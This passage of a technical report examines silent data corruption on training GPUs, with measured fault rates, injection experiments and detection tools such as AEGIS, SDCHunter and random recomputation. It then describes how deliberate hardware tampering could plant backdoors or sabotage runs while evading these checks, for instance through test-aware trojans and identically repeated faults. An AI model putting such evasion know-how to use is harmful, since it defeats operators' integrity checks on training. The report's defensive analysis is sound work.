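The attack reads secrets and forges reports but doesn't change any weights. It matters for training because a forged report could hide that a job is running without protection, which would leave the host free to alter the job. A remote intruder can't install an interposer, so the main risk comes from a dishonest cloud provider or technician. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept reports only from specific processors known to be in secure locations. A developer with its own data centre could do this fairly easily, since it already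 knows which processors it has bought and where they are.

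## What naturally faulty hardware does to training

Accidental hardware faults have corrupted training runs on production hardware, often without anyone noticing at first, and attestation doesn't detect them. They are the closest thing to field evidence on deliberate tampering, and they show how much error a run can tolerate. But because nobody chose the errors, they are weak evidence of what an attacker could make a model do.

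### How often it happens

Meta attributed six interruptions during a 54-day period of its Llama 3 run to silent data corruption. These were 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Ma and colleagues report that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

On 16,384 GPUs, Meta's rate was about one event per

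16,384 × 54 × 24 / 6 ≈ 3.5 million GPU-hours.

A newer figure from ByteDance is higher, probably because its system checked for corruption throughout training instead of waiting for a visible failure. Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as an unexpected NaN in the loss. At these rates, a run the size of Meta's would have about 11 incidents in 54 days, and engineers who relied on visible failures would notice about two.

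Meta counted six, so its run may have had many more that nobody noticed. The comparison is rough, because the companies may differ in their hardware, how strictly they test it beforehand and what they count as an event. ByteDance's rate fell from 13 incidents in the first half of the period to five in the second, as engineers removed the faulty GPUs. At ByteDance's average rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an incident about every 19 hours.

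DeepSeek has warned that silent corruption can spread across many training steps and affect the model's quality. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* cites the warning but gives no rate for DeepSeek's runs.

Hardware can also become faulty with use. When Zheng and colleagues tracked when confirmed faults first appeared in ByteDance's GPUs, they found that tests before deployment caught only 25%. Another 25% appeared within two months of deployment, 10% within six months and 40% after around a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that the load of training can activate hidden defects that would pass a factory stress test.

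### What a faulty GPU gets wrong

Every incident that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same GPU, which points to lasting defects rather than chance events such as cosmic rays. But the errors were erratic. When the team ran a small training program 50 times on one GPU with identical settings, the loss differed in only one run. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated that multiplication about 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10^20, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The fault appeared only when the inputs were within certain ranges.

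Zheng and colleagues reran the workload that had exposed each defective GPU. Some GPUs produced errors in every run, and others in about one run in 100 million. One GPU's errors were so small that they could easily disappear in later calculations. Temperatures, clock speeds and ECC error counts looked the same as on healthy GPUs, so they could not be used to spot the defective ones.

Real faults also have a structure. In one case at ByteDance, the wrong values appeared at regular intervals in the output, mostly in groups of four neighbours, and Lei and colleagues traced them to a single execution unit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, which simulated faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU, describes patterns of several flipped bits, as well as errors that cluster among threads running together. Experiments that flip bits at random therefore only approximate a faulty chip.

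One of ByteDance's cases came from high-bandwidth memory. A GPU saved a 32-bit number during the forward pass, and one bit had changed by the time the backward pass read it. ECC should repair a single flip, but it didn't respond, and Lei and colleagues suspect that the protection had failed. This seems to be rare, since Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as the source of the faults they studied at the same company. The case shows that ECC can occasionally miss even a single flip, but it is not evidence that Rowhammer works on this memory.

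### Fifteen faulty servers

Ma and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on real faulty hardware. A cloud provider lent them 15 servers that had failed its tests. Some were healthy at first and began to fail after being used for training, so they resemble the machines that could corrupt a real run.

The team paired each faulty server with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, with the same data in the same order. A compiler fixed the order of every calculation, and all the healthy servers gave identical results down to the last bit. Any difference within a pair therefore came from the faulty hardware.

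The experiment had three stages, which separated the immediate effect of an error from its accumulated effect.

In the first stage, the team compared the results of each attention and feed-forward block (the two main parts of a layer) and replaced any wrong values before they could affect the next block. The model had 16 layers and about half the parameters of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Twelve of the 15 servers produced errors in this test. On the worst, about 2.9% of the attention outputs in the forward pass were wrong, while on several others the share was below one in a billion. The errors came in bursts separated by long error-free periods.

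On one server, the wrong values differed from the correct ones by an average of more than 100 times the correct value in the worst forward-pass measurement, and by up to about 10^13 times in the backward pass. Ratios this large can arise when the correct value is close to zero, so the wrong values weren't necessarily enormous.

In the second stage, the servers trained a 32-layer model of the same size as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The team let errors spread through a whole step, compared the gradients and then copied the healthy server's weights to the faulty one. They measured the error as

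‖*g*′ − *g*‖ / ‖*g*‖,

where *g* is the correct gradient, *g*′ is the faulty server's gradient and ‖ ‖ is the norm. Even at its worst step, the worst server had an error of only 5.1%. Two others reached 3.7%, and the remaining 12 stayed below 2%. Large errors in a few intermediate values had therefore become a small error in the gradient as a whole.

In the third stage, nobody corrected the errors. Over 2,500 steps of pretraining, every faulty server's loss was almost identical to its healthy partner's, but their weights moved steadily apart. One server made no errors for the first 450 steps, so its weights matched its partner's exactly. After its first error, they also began to drift apart quickly.

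Most of the servers drifted at similar speeds, although some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly acts as a trigger. It pushes training onto a slightly different path, and the training process then widens the gap by itself. Suppose the gap between two sets of weights grows by 5% per step. An initial error 1,000 times as large then gives only a head start of

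ln 1,000 / ln 1.05 ≈ 142 steps,

after which the two gaps grow in the same way. (The 5% is an invented figure, and a real gap would not keep growing at a constant rate.)

The team also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a public model with about 7 billion parameters, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. Some answers differed, but apart from one failed run, the faulty hardware changed no more answers than reordering the training data did on the healthy server. Reordering, an ordinary source of randomness in training, changed 6.7% of the answers on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, and 57% on a set of mathematics problems.

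That failure occurred on CosmosQA, where the loss spiked on several faulty servers. Training usually recovered, but on one server the spike came near the end, and the finished model got every question wrong, while the model trained on the healthy server scored 90.8%. The same faulty server produced normal models on the mathematics problems and on another science test, so the damage depended on the task as well as the hardware.

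The experiment may overstate or understate the harm faulty hardware would do in a large run. Each model trained entirely on one faulty server, so no healthy replicas diluted the errors as they would in a large run. But 2,500 steps is a small part of pretraining, and longer runs might reach stages where errors do more harm. The checks also made the accelerators less busy, which seems to have reduced the number of faults. One server rarely made errors when the team checked every block, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they checked less often.

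### When training is less stable

A follow-up by researchers at Amazon, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, used 12 faulty servers to find out when errors become harmful. The researchers trained a 24-layer model for 5,000 steps with different settings.

With an ordinary learning rate of 0.0005, the worst final loss on a faulty server was only 0.17% higher than on a healthy one. At ten times that learning rate, the healthy server trained successfully, but training on one faulty server broke down completely. When training started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000 with the same high learning rate, the worst loss was only 0.05% higher. The early part of training, when the learning rate is still rising, was therefore much more sensitive to errors.

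The effects also depended on model size. One server made no errors with the standard model, but a model with wider layers eventually produced NaN values on it. Skipping those steps didn't help, because the gradients kept growing and training later diverged. A larger model may trigger more faults by keeping the hardware busier, and faults may also push its calculations beyond the range of the number format more easily.

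These results make it risky to assume that a large run will tolerate errors just because a small one did. They also mean that the same defect can go unnoticed in one project and ruin another.

### Faults that researchers injected

Researchers can't choose when a broken GPU fails or which calculation it corrupts. They can control both by injecting faults, but these artificial faults are less realistic.

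In *TrainSDC*, Xia and colleagues compared faults in different parts of two small language models, with 124 million and 135 million parameters. In 1% of training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 randomly chosen numbers in one component's output. They measured the largest rise in the loss during training and the difference remaining at the end, and compared both with the normal variation between fault-free runs.

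Faults in the queries and keys of attention layers caused only modest jumps in the loss but left the largest deviations at the end. Comparing one token's query with the other tokens' keys determines how much the token draws on each of them. Faults in the values, which hold the information it draws, and in the feed-forward blocks caused large jumps in the loss, but these mostly faded.

For example, suppose a token should take 90% of its information from one word and 10% from another, and a fault reverses those shares. The result is still a mixture of two normal sets of numbers, so its size looks ordinary, but the model has relied mostly on the wrong word and the resulting gradients are slightly wrong. Other faults can produce enormous values, which are easier to notice.

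The pattern held when Xia and colleagues changed the layer, the number of corrupted values and the frequency of the faults. In the backward pass, the location of the fault mattered much less, and faults in most components caused similarly large deviations.

In tests on models with 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, corrupting ten numbers in each of 813 events raised the final loss by 0.017 on the larger model and 0.023 on the smaller one. On new text, the damaged models' most likely next token still matched that of the undamaged models 94.2% and 93.1% of the time, respectively. With 100,000 corrupted numbers per event, training collapsed.

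*Exploring Silent Data Corruption*, published in April 2026, injected faults closer to the hardware. Its experiments altered one input to a matrix multiplication as the GPU carried out the instruction, then restored the original number so that only the result was wrong. The models had 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. For one fault that it studied in detail, the smallest model's loss after 1,000 steps depended strongly on how often the fault occurred:

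| Frequency of the fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| No fault | 4.30 |
| One step in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| One step in 100 | 4.33 |
| One step in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Occasional errors had no measurable effect on the loss, because training had time to recover between them. But every run with a fault ended with different weights from the fault-free run, including the many runs with normal loss. A larger change in the weights didn't always mean a higher loss.

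This study found the forward pass fairly robust, whereas Xia and colleagues found lasting damage from forward-pass faults in the queries and keys. Xia and colleagues corrupted up to 100,000 numbers at once, which may explain the difference. Both studies used fault rates far above those in real clusters, so their losses do not predict those of a production run.

An earlier study, *Understanding and Mitigating Hardware Failures in Deep Learning Training Systems* (2023), covered other kinds of neural network. Yi He and colleagues simulated hardware faults during training and worked out which conditions made it unstable. They showed that intermittent faults can silently corrupt training and make a model converge less well. Ma and colleagues point out that the models it used were small compared with modern language models.

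He et al. proposed detecting hardware faults by looking for values outside mathematically derived limits in the optimizer's gradient history and the network's normalization layers. When Zheng et al. tried this on cases from ByteDance, they found half of the defective GPUs. The other half apparently caused errors without pushing those values outside the limits.

Zheng and colleagues also deliberately altered healthy training runs, changing 10% of the numbers in their tensors by 1% or 10%. The loss initially differed by less than 5% from that of an unaltered run, and the difference became harder to distinguish as training continued. On real defective GPUs, the first wrong number appeared well before any change in the loss.

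### Drift and directed change

Faulty hardware can change a model's weights for thousands of steps while the loss looks normal, so an attacker who caused small errors might also go unnoticed by anyone watching only the loss. The finished weights would be hard to judge too. A difference in weights between two runs is not by itself a sign of tampering, because healthy runs with different data orders also end with different weights.

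But causing drift is very different from planting a backdoor. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the fault knocked training off its original path, and the training data then led the model to another good solution. The fault had almost no influence on which solution the model reached. To plant a backdoor, an attacker must choose the solution, and it must make the model respond to a trigger absent from the training data.

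Flip counts from different experiments show how much that choice matters. Xia and colleagues made about 32,500 random flips in the sparse test on their billion-parameter model (four bits in each of ten numbers, 813 times), and the main result was a slightly worse model. *DeepVenom* planted working backdoors in image classifiers with 11 to 49 flips. The two experiments used different models, and *DeepVenom* changed weights rather than intermediate results. But its attacker also calculated every flip from a close copy of the victim's model, whereas accidental faults are not chosen using any knowledge of the model.

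A defect can also produce errors that are consistently biased in one direction, but that direction depends on the physical defect and the numbers being processed, not on what an attacker wants the model to learn.

None of these experiments tested whether the drifted models responded to a secret trigger. They measured loss, weights and performance on ordinary inputs, which a well-made backdoor would leave almost unchanged. There is no particular reason to expect a random fault to create a trigger an attacker could use, but normal test scores alone couldn't rule out one planted deliberately.

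The evidence is more direct for sabotage, since one faulty server ruined a fine-tuned model and another made a training run diverge, both by accident. In a large run, though, healthy replicas would dilute such errors.

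## Whether fault screening and recomputation would expose deliberate tampering

Data centres already check for hardware that calculates wrongly. Most of these checks don't depend on what caused the error, so they could catch deliberate errors as well as accidental ones. But a test catches only errors that occur while it is running, and an attacker may be able to influence when they occur.

### Tests before a machine joins a run

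Ma and colleagues describe the tests at the cloud provider that lent them its faulty servers. The manufacturer tests the accelerators, and more tests are run once the system is assembled. After installation, the provider stress-tests the compute units and the communication between accelerators. Finally, the server trains a small language model, and the provider compares the output with known correct values.

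According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a secondhand source, Meta sees silent corruption in about one device per thousand. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would include about 16 faulty ones for screening to find. Meta uses three detection tools across its data centres, including one called Fleetscanner.

Estimates vary widely of how many faulty GPUs the chip vendor's diagnostic tests catch. Lei and colleagues cite about 70% from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), but in their own trial the tests caught only two of eight faulty machines. Zheng and colleagues, also at ByteDance, report 30% for the vendor's tools and 20% for GPU-Burn, a popular stress test.

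Earlier screening probably explains much of the difference. Suppose 100 faulty GPUs arrive and the tests catch 70. The other 30 have faults that these tests are bad at finding, so repeating the tests will catch fewer than 70% of them. Lei and colleagues' eight machines had all passed strict testing before entering the training cluster.

Erratic faults need many repetitions. If the ByteDance GPU that went wrong in one of 50 identical runs had a true error rate of 2% per run, a single test run would miss it 98% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error, the operator would need

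ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 149 runs.

Long tests also take time away from training. According to Lei and colleagues, identifying one faulty GPU with vendor diagnostics takes more than eight hours. Stopping a whole cluster for eight hours would use up 0.6% of a 54-day run.

### Tests between jobs

The provider in Ma and colleagues' study retests a server whenever a customer returns it, even if the customer noticed nothing wrong. This doesn't help during a training run that occupies the same servers for months. *Gemini* (2023) describes how Google addressed this by continually scanning idle machines and hot standbys (spare machines ready to replace a failed one). Machines in active use still aren't scanned until they become idle.

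A GPU that passes tests between jobs can still be faulty. After a diagnostic tool found a memory fault in one GPU, Lei and colleagues restarted it, and the GPU then passed every offline test. A month later it corrupted training again, and the tool reported the same fault.

### Monitoring a run as it happens

Watching the loss and the gradient norm adds almost no overhead but finds few faults. Zheng and colleagues found that these signals revealed 25% of the defective GPUs in their production records. When they injected faults, the loss revealed 16% of them, on average 127 steps late. They also tried Hardware Sentinel, a Meta tool that looks for signs of bad hardware in software failures, which found 17.5% of the defective GPUs.

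AEGIS, the system that Lei and colleagues built, checks the arithmetic itself. One of its methods adds up the result of a matrix multiplication in two ways. Take two small matrices:

*A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. AEGIS can get the same totals without the full product. It adds up the rows of *B*, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies *A* by those two numbers:

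1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

If a faulty unit returns 54 instead of 50, the second row of the product adds up to 97 instead of 93. For large matrices, the second calculation takes far less computation than the first.

In practice, rounding makes it harder to catch errors with a checksum. Ma and colleagues tried a similar checksum and found it unreliable, so they recommended repeating calculations instead. Lei and colleagues avoided this problem by adding up the results inside the chip, in 32-bit form, before the GPU rounds them to bfloat16. With the rounded results, an error had to be roughly 10,000 times as large for the checksum to catch it as reliably.

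AEGIS also uses work that training already repeats. To save memory, many programs discard activations after the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the two results, which should match exactly. This method accounted for 12 of its 18 detections at ByteDance.

When a checksum looks wrong, AEGIS repeats the suspect calculation while the GPU waits for data from another pipeline stage. Checking every matrix multiplication slowed training by up to 2.6%. In production, AEGIS checked only a random sample, which kept the slowdown to 0.86%.

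AEGIS had few false alarms. It reports an error only after confirming it, although one confirmed mismatch turned out to be a software bug. A separate warning system, which looks for unusual checksum differences between replicas, raised 21 alerts. Eleven came from GPUs with reproducible faults, and six from a single GPU that never faulted in offline tests. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common. The team knows of one faulty GPU that AEGIS missed, because the error occurred in a part of the program it didn't cover.

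### Running calculations twice

The most thorough approach is to run every computation twice. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on up to 32 H200 GPUs. Like AEGIS, it reuses the activations that training already recalculates, and it runs the remaining repeats when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It processed 12 to 35% more data than simple duplication would have, and was 3 to 14% slower than training without protection.

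The protection that Xia and colleagues propose in *TrainSDC* duplicates much less. It has three parts:

- It calculates the queries and keys of every attention layer twice, because errors there did the most lasting damage in their experiments.
- It monitors how much the activations grow or shrink at selected layers, and raises an alarm if one replica differs sharply from the others.
- It multiplies the loss by 2^15 before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same number afterwards. This leaves the update unchanged but makes a random bit flip less harmful in between.

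The third part works because of how computers store exponents. A gradient of 2^−20 has the exponent code 107 (binary 01101011), and flipping bit 4 from 0 to 1 would multiply the gradient by 65,536. After scaling, the code is 122 (01111010), so flipping the same bit would divide the gradient by 65,536 instead, which does much less damage.

On six A100 GPUs, the protection slowed a model with 1 billion parameters by 1.65% and one with 0.6 billion by 6.76%. It detected 71% and 63% of the faults injected into the forward pass, but only 43% and 41% when a fault corrupted just ten numbers. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps, and a false alarm requires repeating only one step.

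Xia and colleagues also measured the slowdown from other methods on the same two models. The slowdown was 12.1% and 11.2% for the detector of harmful updates from *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, and 7.65% and 36.7% for ATTNChecker, which checks attention layers.

### Replaying a suspect step

Deterministic replay repeats a training step exactly, so any difference in the result points to a fault. Google used it to find the machine responsible for an error when training its first Gemini models, and Lei and colleagues report that Google also reran suspicious calculations when training Gemini 2.5. Zheng and colleagues note that Google hasn't disclosed how its system works.

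Repeating a training computation exactly is difficult because computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A large cluster may add its gradients in a different order after a network card fails or the number of GPUs changes. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, moving a job to a different number of GPUs changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

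ByteDance therefore fixes the random numbers, calculation methods and order of communication throughout its production runs. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. The small effect on speed is important because exact repetition is also the main requirement for catching deliberate errors.

ByteRobust uses replay to locate a faulty machine. With 16 machines arranged in a four-by-four grid, the operator could replay the work on each row and then on each column. If the third row and second column both give wrong results, the machine where they cross is probably the faulty one. This takes much more computing when the fault rarely affects results. Zheng and colleagues estimate that diagnosing a fault that visibly affects the loss in 0.01% of steps would take nearly three times as much computing as the entire training run.

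The SDCHunter system starts when engineers notice something wrong, such as a spike in the loss. It divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares fingerprints of the numbers passing between pipeline stages. This takes fewer than 100 steps and adds at most 3.9% to the running time. The job can resume within an hour without the suspect group of GPUs, while engineers search offline for the faulty one.

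SDCHunter identified 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Zheng and colleagues report 100% coverage on production cases, but these appear to be the same 40 GPUs, so the result doesn't show how many defective GPUs SDCHunter missed. In a fairer test, SDCHunter caught 91% of injected faults.

| Check | Faults found | Cost | What it compares the result with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor diagnostics | 25 to 70% of faulty machines or GPUs | More than 8 hours to identify one GPU | Known answers |
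| Loss and gradient norm | 25% of faulty GPUs | Almost none | Earlier steps |
| AEGIS | All 8 faulty machines, in ten runs on each | 0.86% in production | Mainly a second result from the same GPU |
| *SpareTrain* | Designed to check every operation | 3–14% | A second result from the same GPU |
| *TrainSDC* protection | 63% and 71% of injected forward-pass faults | 1.65% and 6.76% | The same GPU and other replicas |
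| SDCHunter | 91% of injected faults | Up to 3.9% while in use | Other replicas |

### What changes when the fault is deliberate

Tests with known answers rely on faults behaving the same under test as in normal use, but even accidental faults don't always do so. On two of ByteDance's defective GPUs, heavy monitoring lowered the error rate, probably because it changed the timing of operations inside the chip. Ahmed and colleagues built a counter-based trojan that stayed inactive throughout a test. A deliberate fault could do the same, so passing the tests would be weak evidence that a machine was safe.

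Replay systems such as SDCHunter have a different weakness, because they are used only after a problem becomes visible. Sabotaging a run would probably cause a visible problem, but a backdoor could leave the loss looking normal, so nobody would start the replay.

The live checks examine real training work, so an attacker can't avoid them just by behaving well during scheduled tests. However, SpareTrain and most of AEGIS rely on the suspect GPU to produce both of the results they compare. That works well for accidental faults, which are usually too erratic to cause the same mistake twice. Xia and colleagues state this assumption for their method. But a deliberate fault could give the same wrong answer both times, and the results would match.

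Repeating a calculation also can't reveal a change to its inputs, such as an altered master weight or a gradient that a network card changed in transit.

The loss scaling in *TrainSDC* similarly protects against random bit flips but not chosen ones. It improves the average outcome of a flip, and an attacker who can choose which bit to flip isn't limited to that average.

### Unannounced recomputation on another machine

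A stronger check is to repeat randomly chosen real training steps on different hardware. The attacker can't know which steps will be checked. To be sure of avoiding detection, the tampering would have to stay inactive during every step, and then it couldn't affect training.

If the operator rechecks a share *q* of steps, and the tampering changes the result in *k* steps, the chance of catching it at least once is

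1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

| Steps affected | 0.01% rechecked | 0.1% rechecked | 1% rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Recomputing a random sample of training steps is very effective against a small gradient error that an attacker has to repeat for thousands of steps. Recomputing 0.1% of steps would miss an error repeated in 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts.

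Rechecking a sample of steps is much weaker against a few large changes. The attack on fine-tuning by Cai and colleagues averaged no more than 49 flips on any model. Even if every flip fell in a different step, rechecking 0.1% of steps would have only a 4.8% chance of catching at least one. Checksums between updates are a better defence against changes to stored weights.

The computing itself is cheap. Meta's schedule had 1.2 million steps, so 0.1% is 1,200 steps. One replica's share of the hardware, 128 GPUs, could repeat the work of all 128 replicas in turn. It would take about

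1,200 × 128 / 1,200,000 = 13%

of the run's duration. It would have to combine the gradients in the original order to get exactly the same result.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. To repeat a step, the operator needs the weights and optimizer state from just before it, which take up about 5.7 terabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters. If the system saves them only every 1,000 steps, reaching a randomly chosen step means replaying about 500 others. For 1,200 checks, that adds up to half the training run. The operator could save the state more often and decide later which copies to use, but an intruder who noticed the extra saves would know which steps could be checked.

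Ma and colleagues suggest an arrangement that avoids most of this storage. An extra "shadow" replica repeats the work of one other replica at each step, and the system compares their gradients. In Meta's layout, this would need 128 more GPUs, or 0.8% of the cluster. If the system randomly chose which replica to check, it would have a 1 in 128 chance of detecting a fault in any one replica at each affected step. The chance of catching the fault would be 54% after 100 affected steps and 99.96% after 1,000.

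The shadow replica would check gradients before the cluster averages them, so it would miss changes made during averaging or in the optimizer. It would also use the same weights as the replica it was copying, including any that someone had altered. The operator would still need to recheck some complete training steps.

ByteDance already does something similar. Lei and colleagues periodically repeated whole training tasks and compared the losses, which matched each time. They were looking for accidental faults that AEGIS had missed, and comparing losses is much less sensitive than comparing weights.

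### Three conditions for trusting the result

The first condition for exposing tampering through recomputation is that untampered machines produce exactly the same results. If their results differ slightly, the operator has to tolerate small differences, and a small deliberate error could pass as one of them. ByteDance's experience suggests that exact repetition is practical on one type of GPU with the same software.

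The comparison also has to run on a trusted computer, because an intruder who controls that computer can report a match even when the results differ. Ma and colleagues always compared results on the healthy server. The fingerprints need to be stronger too. AEGIS uses a simple fingerprint in which two changes can cancel out, which is unlikely by accident but could be done deliberately. A cryptographic hash would prevent this. The training machine should record its hash before the operator reveals whether that step will be recomputed.

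The last condition, that the second machine must not have the same tampered part, is the hardest to meet. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that comparison fails if all replicas make an identical error. They consider this unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently, but that reasoning doesn't apply if the same tampering affects every replica.

If half of the machines available for rechecking have the tampered part and always reproduce its errors, a random check works only half the time. Rechecking 0.1% of steps is then no better than rechecking 0.05% on untampered machines, and the chance of catching an error in 1,000 steps falls from 63% to 39%. If all the machines have the part, the chance is zero, however many steps the operator repeats.

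The first and last conditions are hard to meet together. Identical machines make exact comparison easy but are more likely to share a tampered part, while a GPU from another manufacturer is more independent but will normally round differently. As a compromise, the operator could use the same type of GPU from a different shipment, with separately obtained firmware and its own management network. That would help against tampered updates and altered shipments, but not against a trojan in the original chip design.

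### Research on verifiable training

Work on verifiable training addresses a similar problem, in which a customer pays an outside company to train a model and wants evidence that it did the agreed work. In proof-of-learning, a scheme from 2021, the company keeps checkpoints and a record of the training data, and the customer repeats some of the steps between checkpoints. The customer must accept small differences in the results because the two use different hardware. Researchers later showed how a dishonest company could exploit that tolerance to produce a convincing record without doing the training.

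In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh found a way to remove the tolerance. Their method calculates at a higher precision than the final result needs, rounds the intermediate results and records which way to round in close cases. Using this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical models. The largest model was a version of GPT-2 with about 117 million parameters, roughly 3,500 times smaller than Meta's largest Llama 3.

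Verde, from 2025, gives the same job to several companies. If their results differ, a referee traces the disagreement to a single operation and repeats only that, so it needs very little computing power. The customer gets the right answer as long as at least one company is honest. Verde also fixes the order of arithmetic so that different types of hardware agree exactly, which makes it somewhat slower than libraries tuned for each chip.

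These methods could help an operator compare training steps on GPUs of different designs. They would still need to work on models thousands of times larger, spread over thousands of accelerators. They also verify only that a company ran the agreed program on the agreed data. If that program contains malicious code, every machine that runs it correctly will reproduce the same backdoor.

### What happens after a machine fails a check

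Operators normally respond to a faulty GPU by removing it and restarting from a checkpoint. This would cut off an attacker who controlled only that machine. An attacker who controlled several machines would lose them one at a time as checks caught them.

An intruder who also controlled the management network or the update system could compromise the replacement too. Repairs may not remove the intruder either, because replacing a GPU leaves the server's BMC and network card in place, along with any altered firmware on them. The faulty servers that Ma and colleagues borrowed were due to be repaired and returned to the production pool, a sensible practice for broken hardware that becomes risky if the machine has been compromised. Before putting a server back into use, the operator would need to reinstall all its firmware from a trusted source and verify the firmware without relying on the device's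 own report.

Replacing a machine doesn't reverse changes that tampering has made to the model's weights. Google's Gemini system recovers from hardware failures by copying the model's state from another replica's memory. This is fast, but it would also copy any weights that the tampering had already changed in every replica. To undo those changes, the operator would need a checkpoint from before the tampering began. If 0.1% of steps were rechecked, tampering that acts at every step would last 1,000 steps on average before a check caught it.

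The usual way of confirming a fault could also mislead investigators. SDCHunter replays the suspicious work on the isolated GPU until the error happens again. A deliberate fault might not reappear once the machine is out of the cluster, and a restart could erase the evidence. Engineers might then conclude that the GPU was healthy. It would be safer to keep a machine out of service if it failed a comparison on real work, even if it passed every later test, and to copy its firmware before restarting it.

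Comparing faulty machines could help separate tampering from wear. ByteDance's defective GPUs failed in different ways, so if several machines made exactly the same mistake on the same inputs, a shared cause would be much more likely. That cause could still be an ordinary software bug or design flaw, so the operator would need to repeat the work with different software and firmware to find out.
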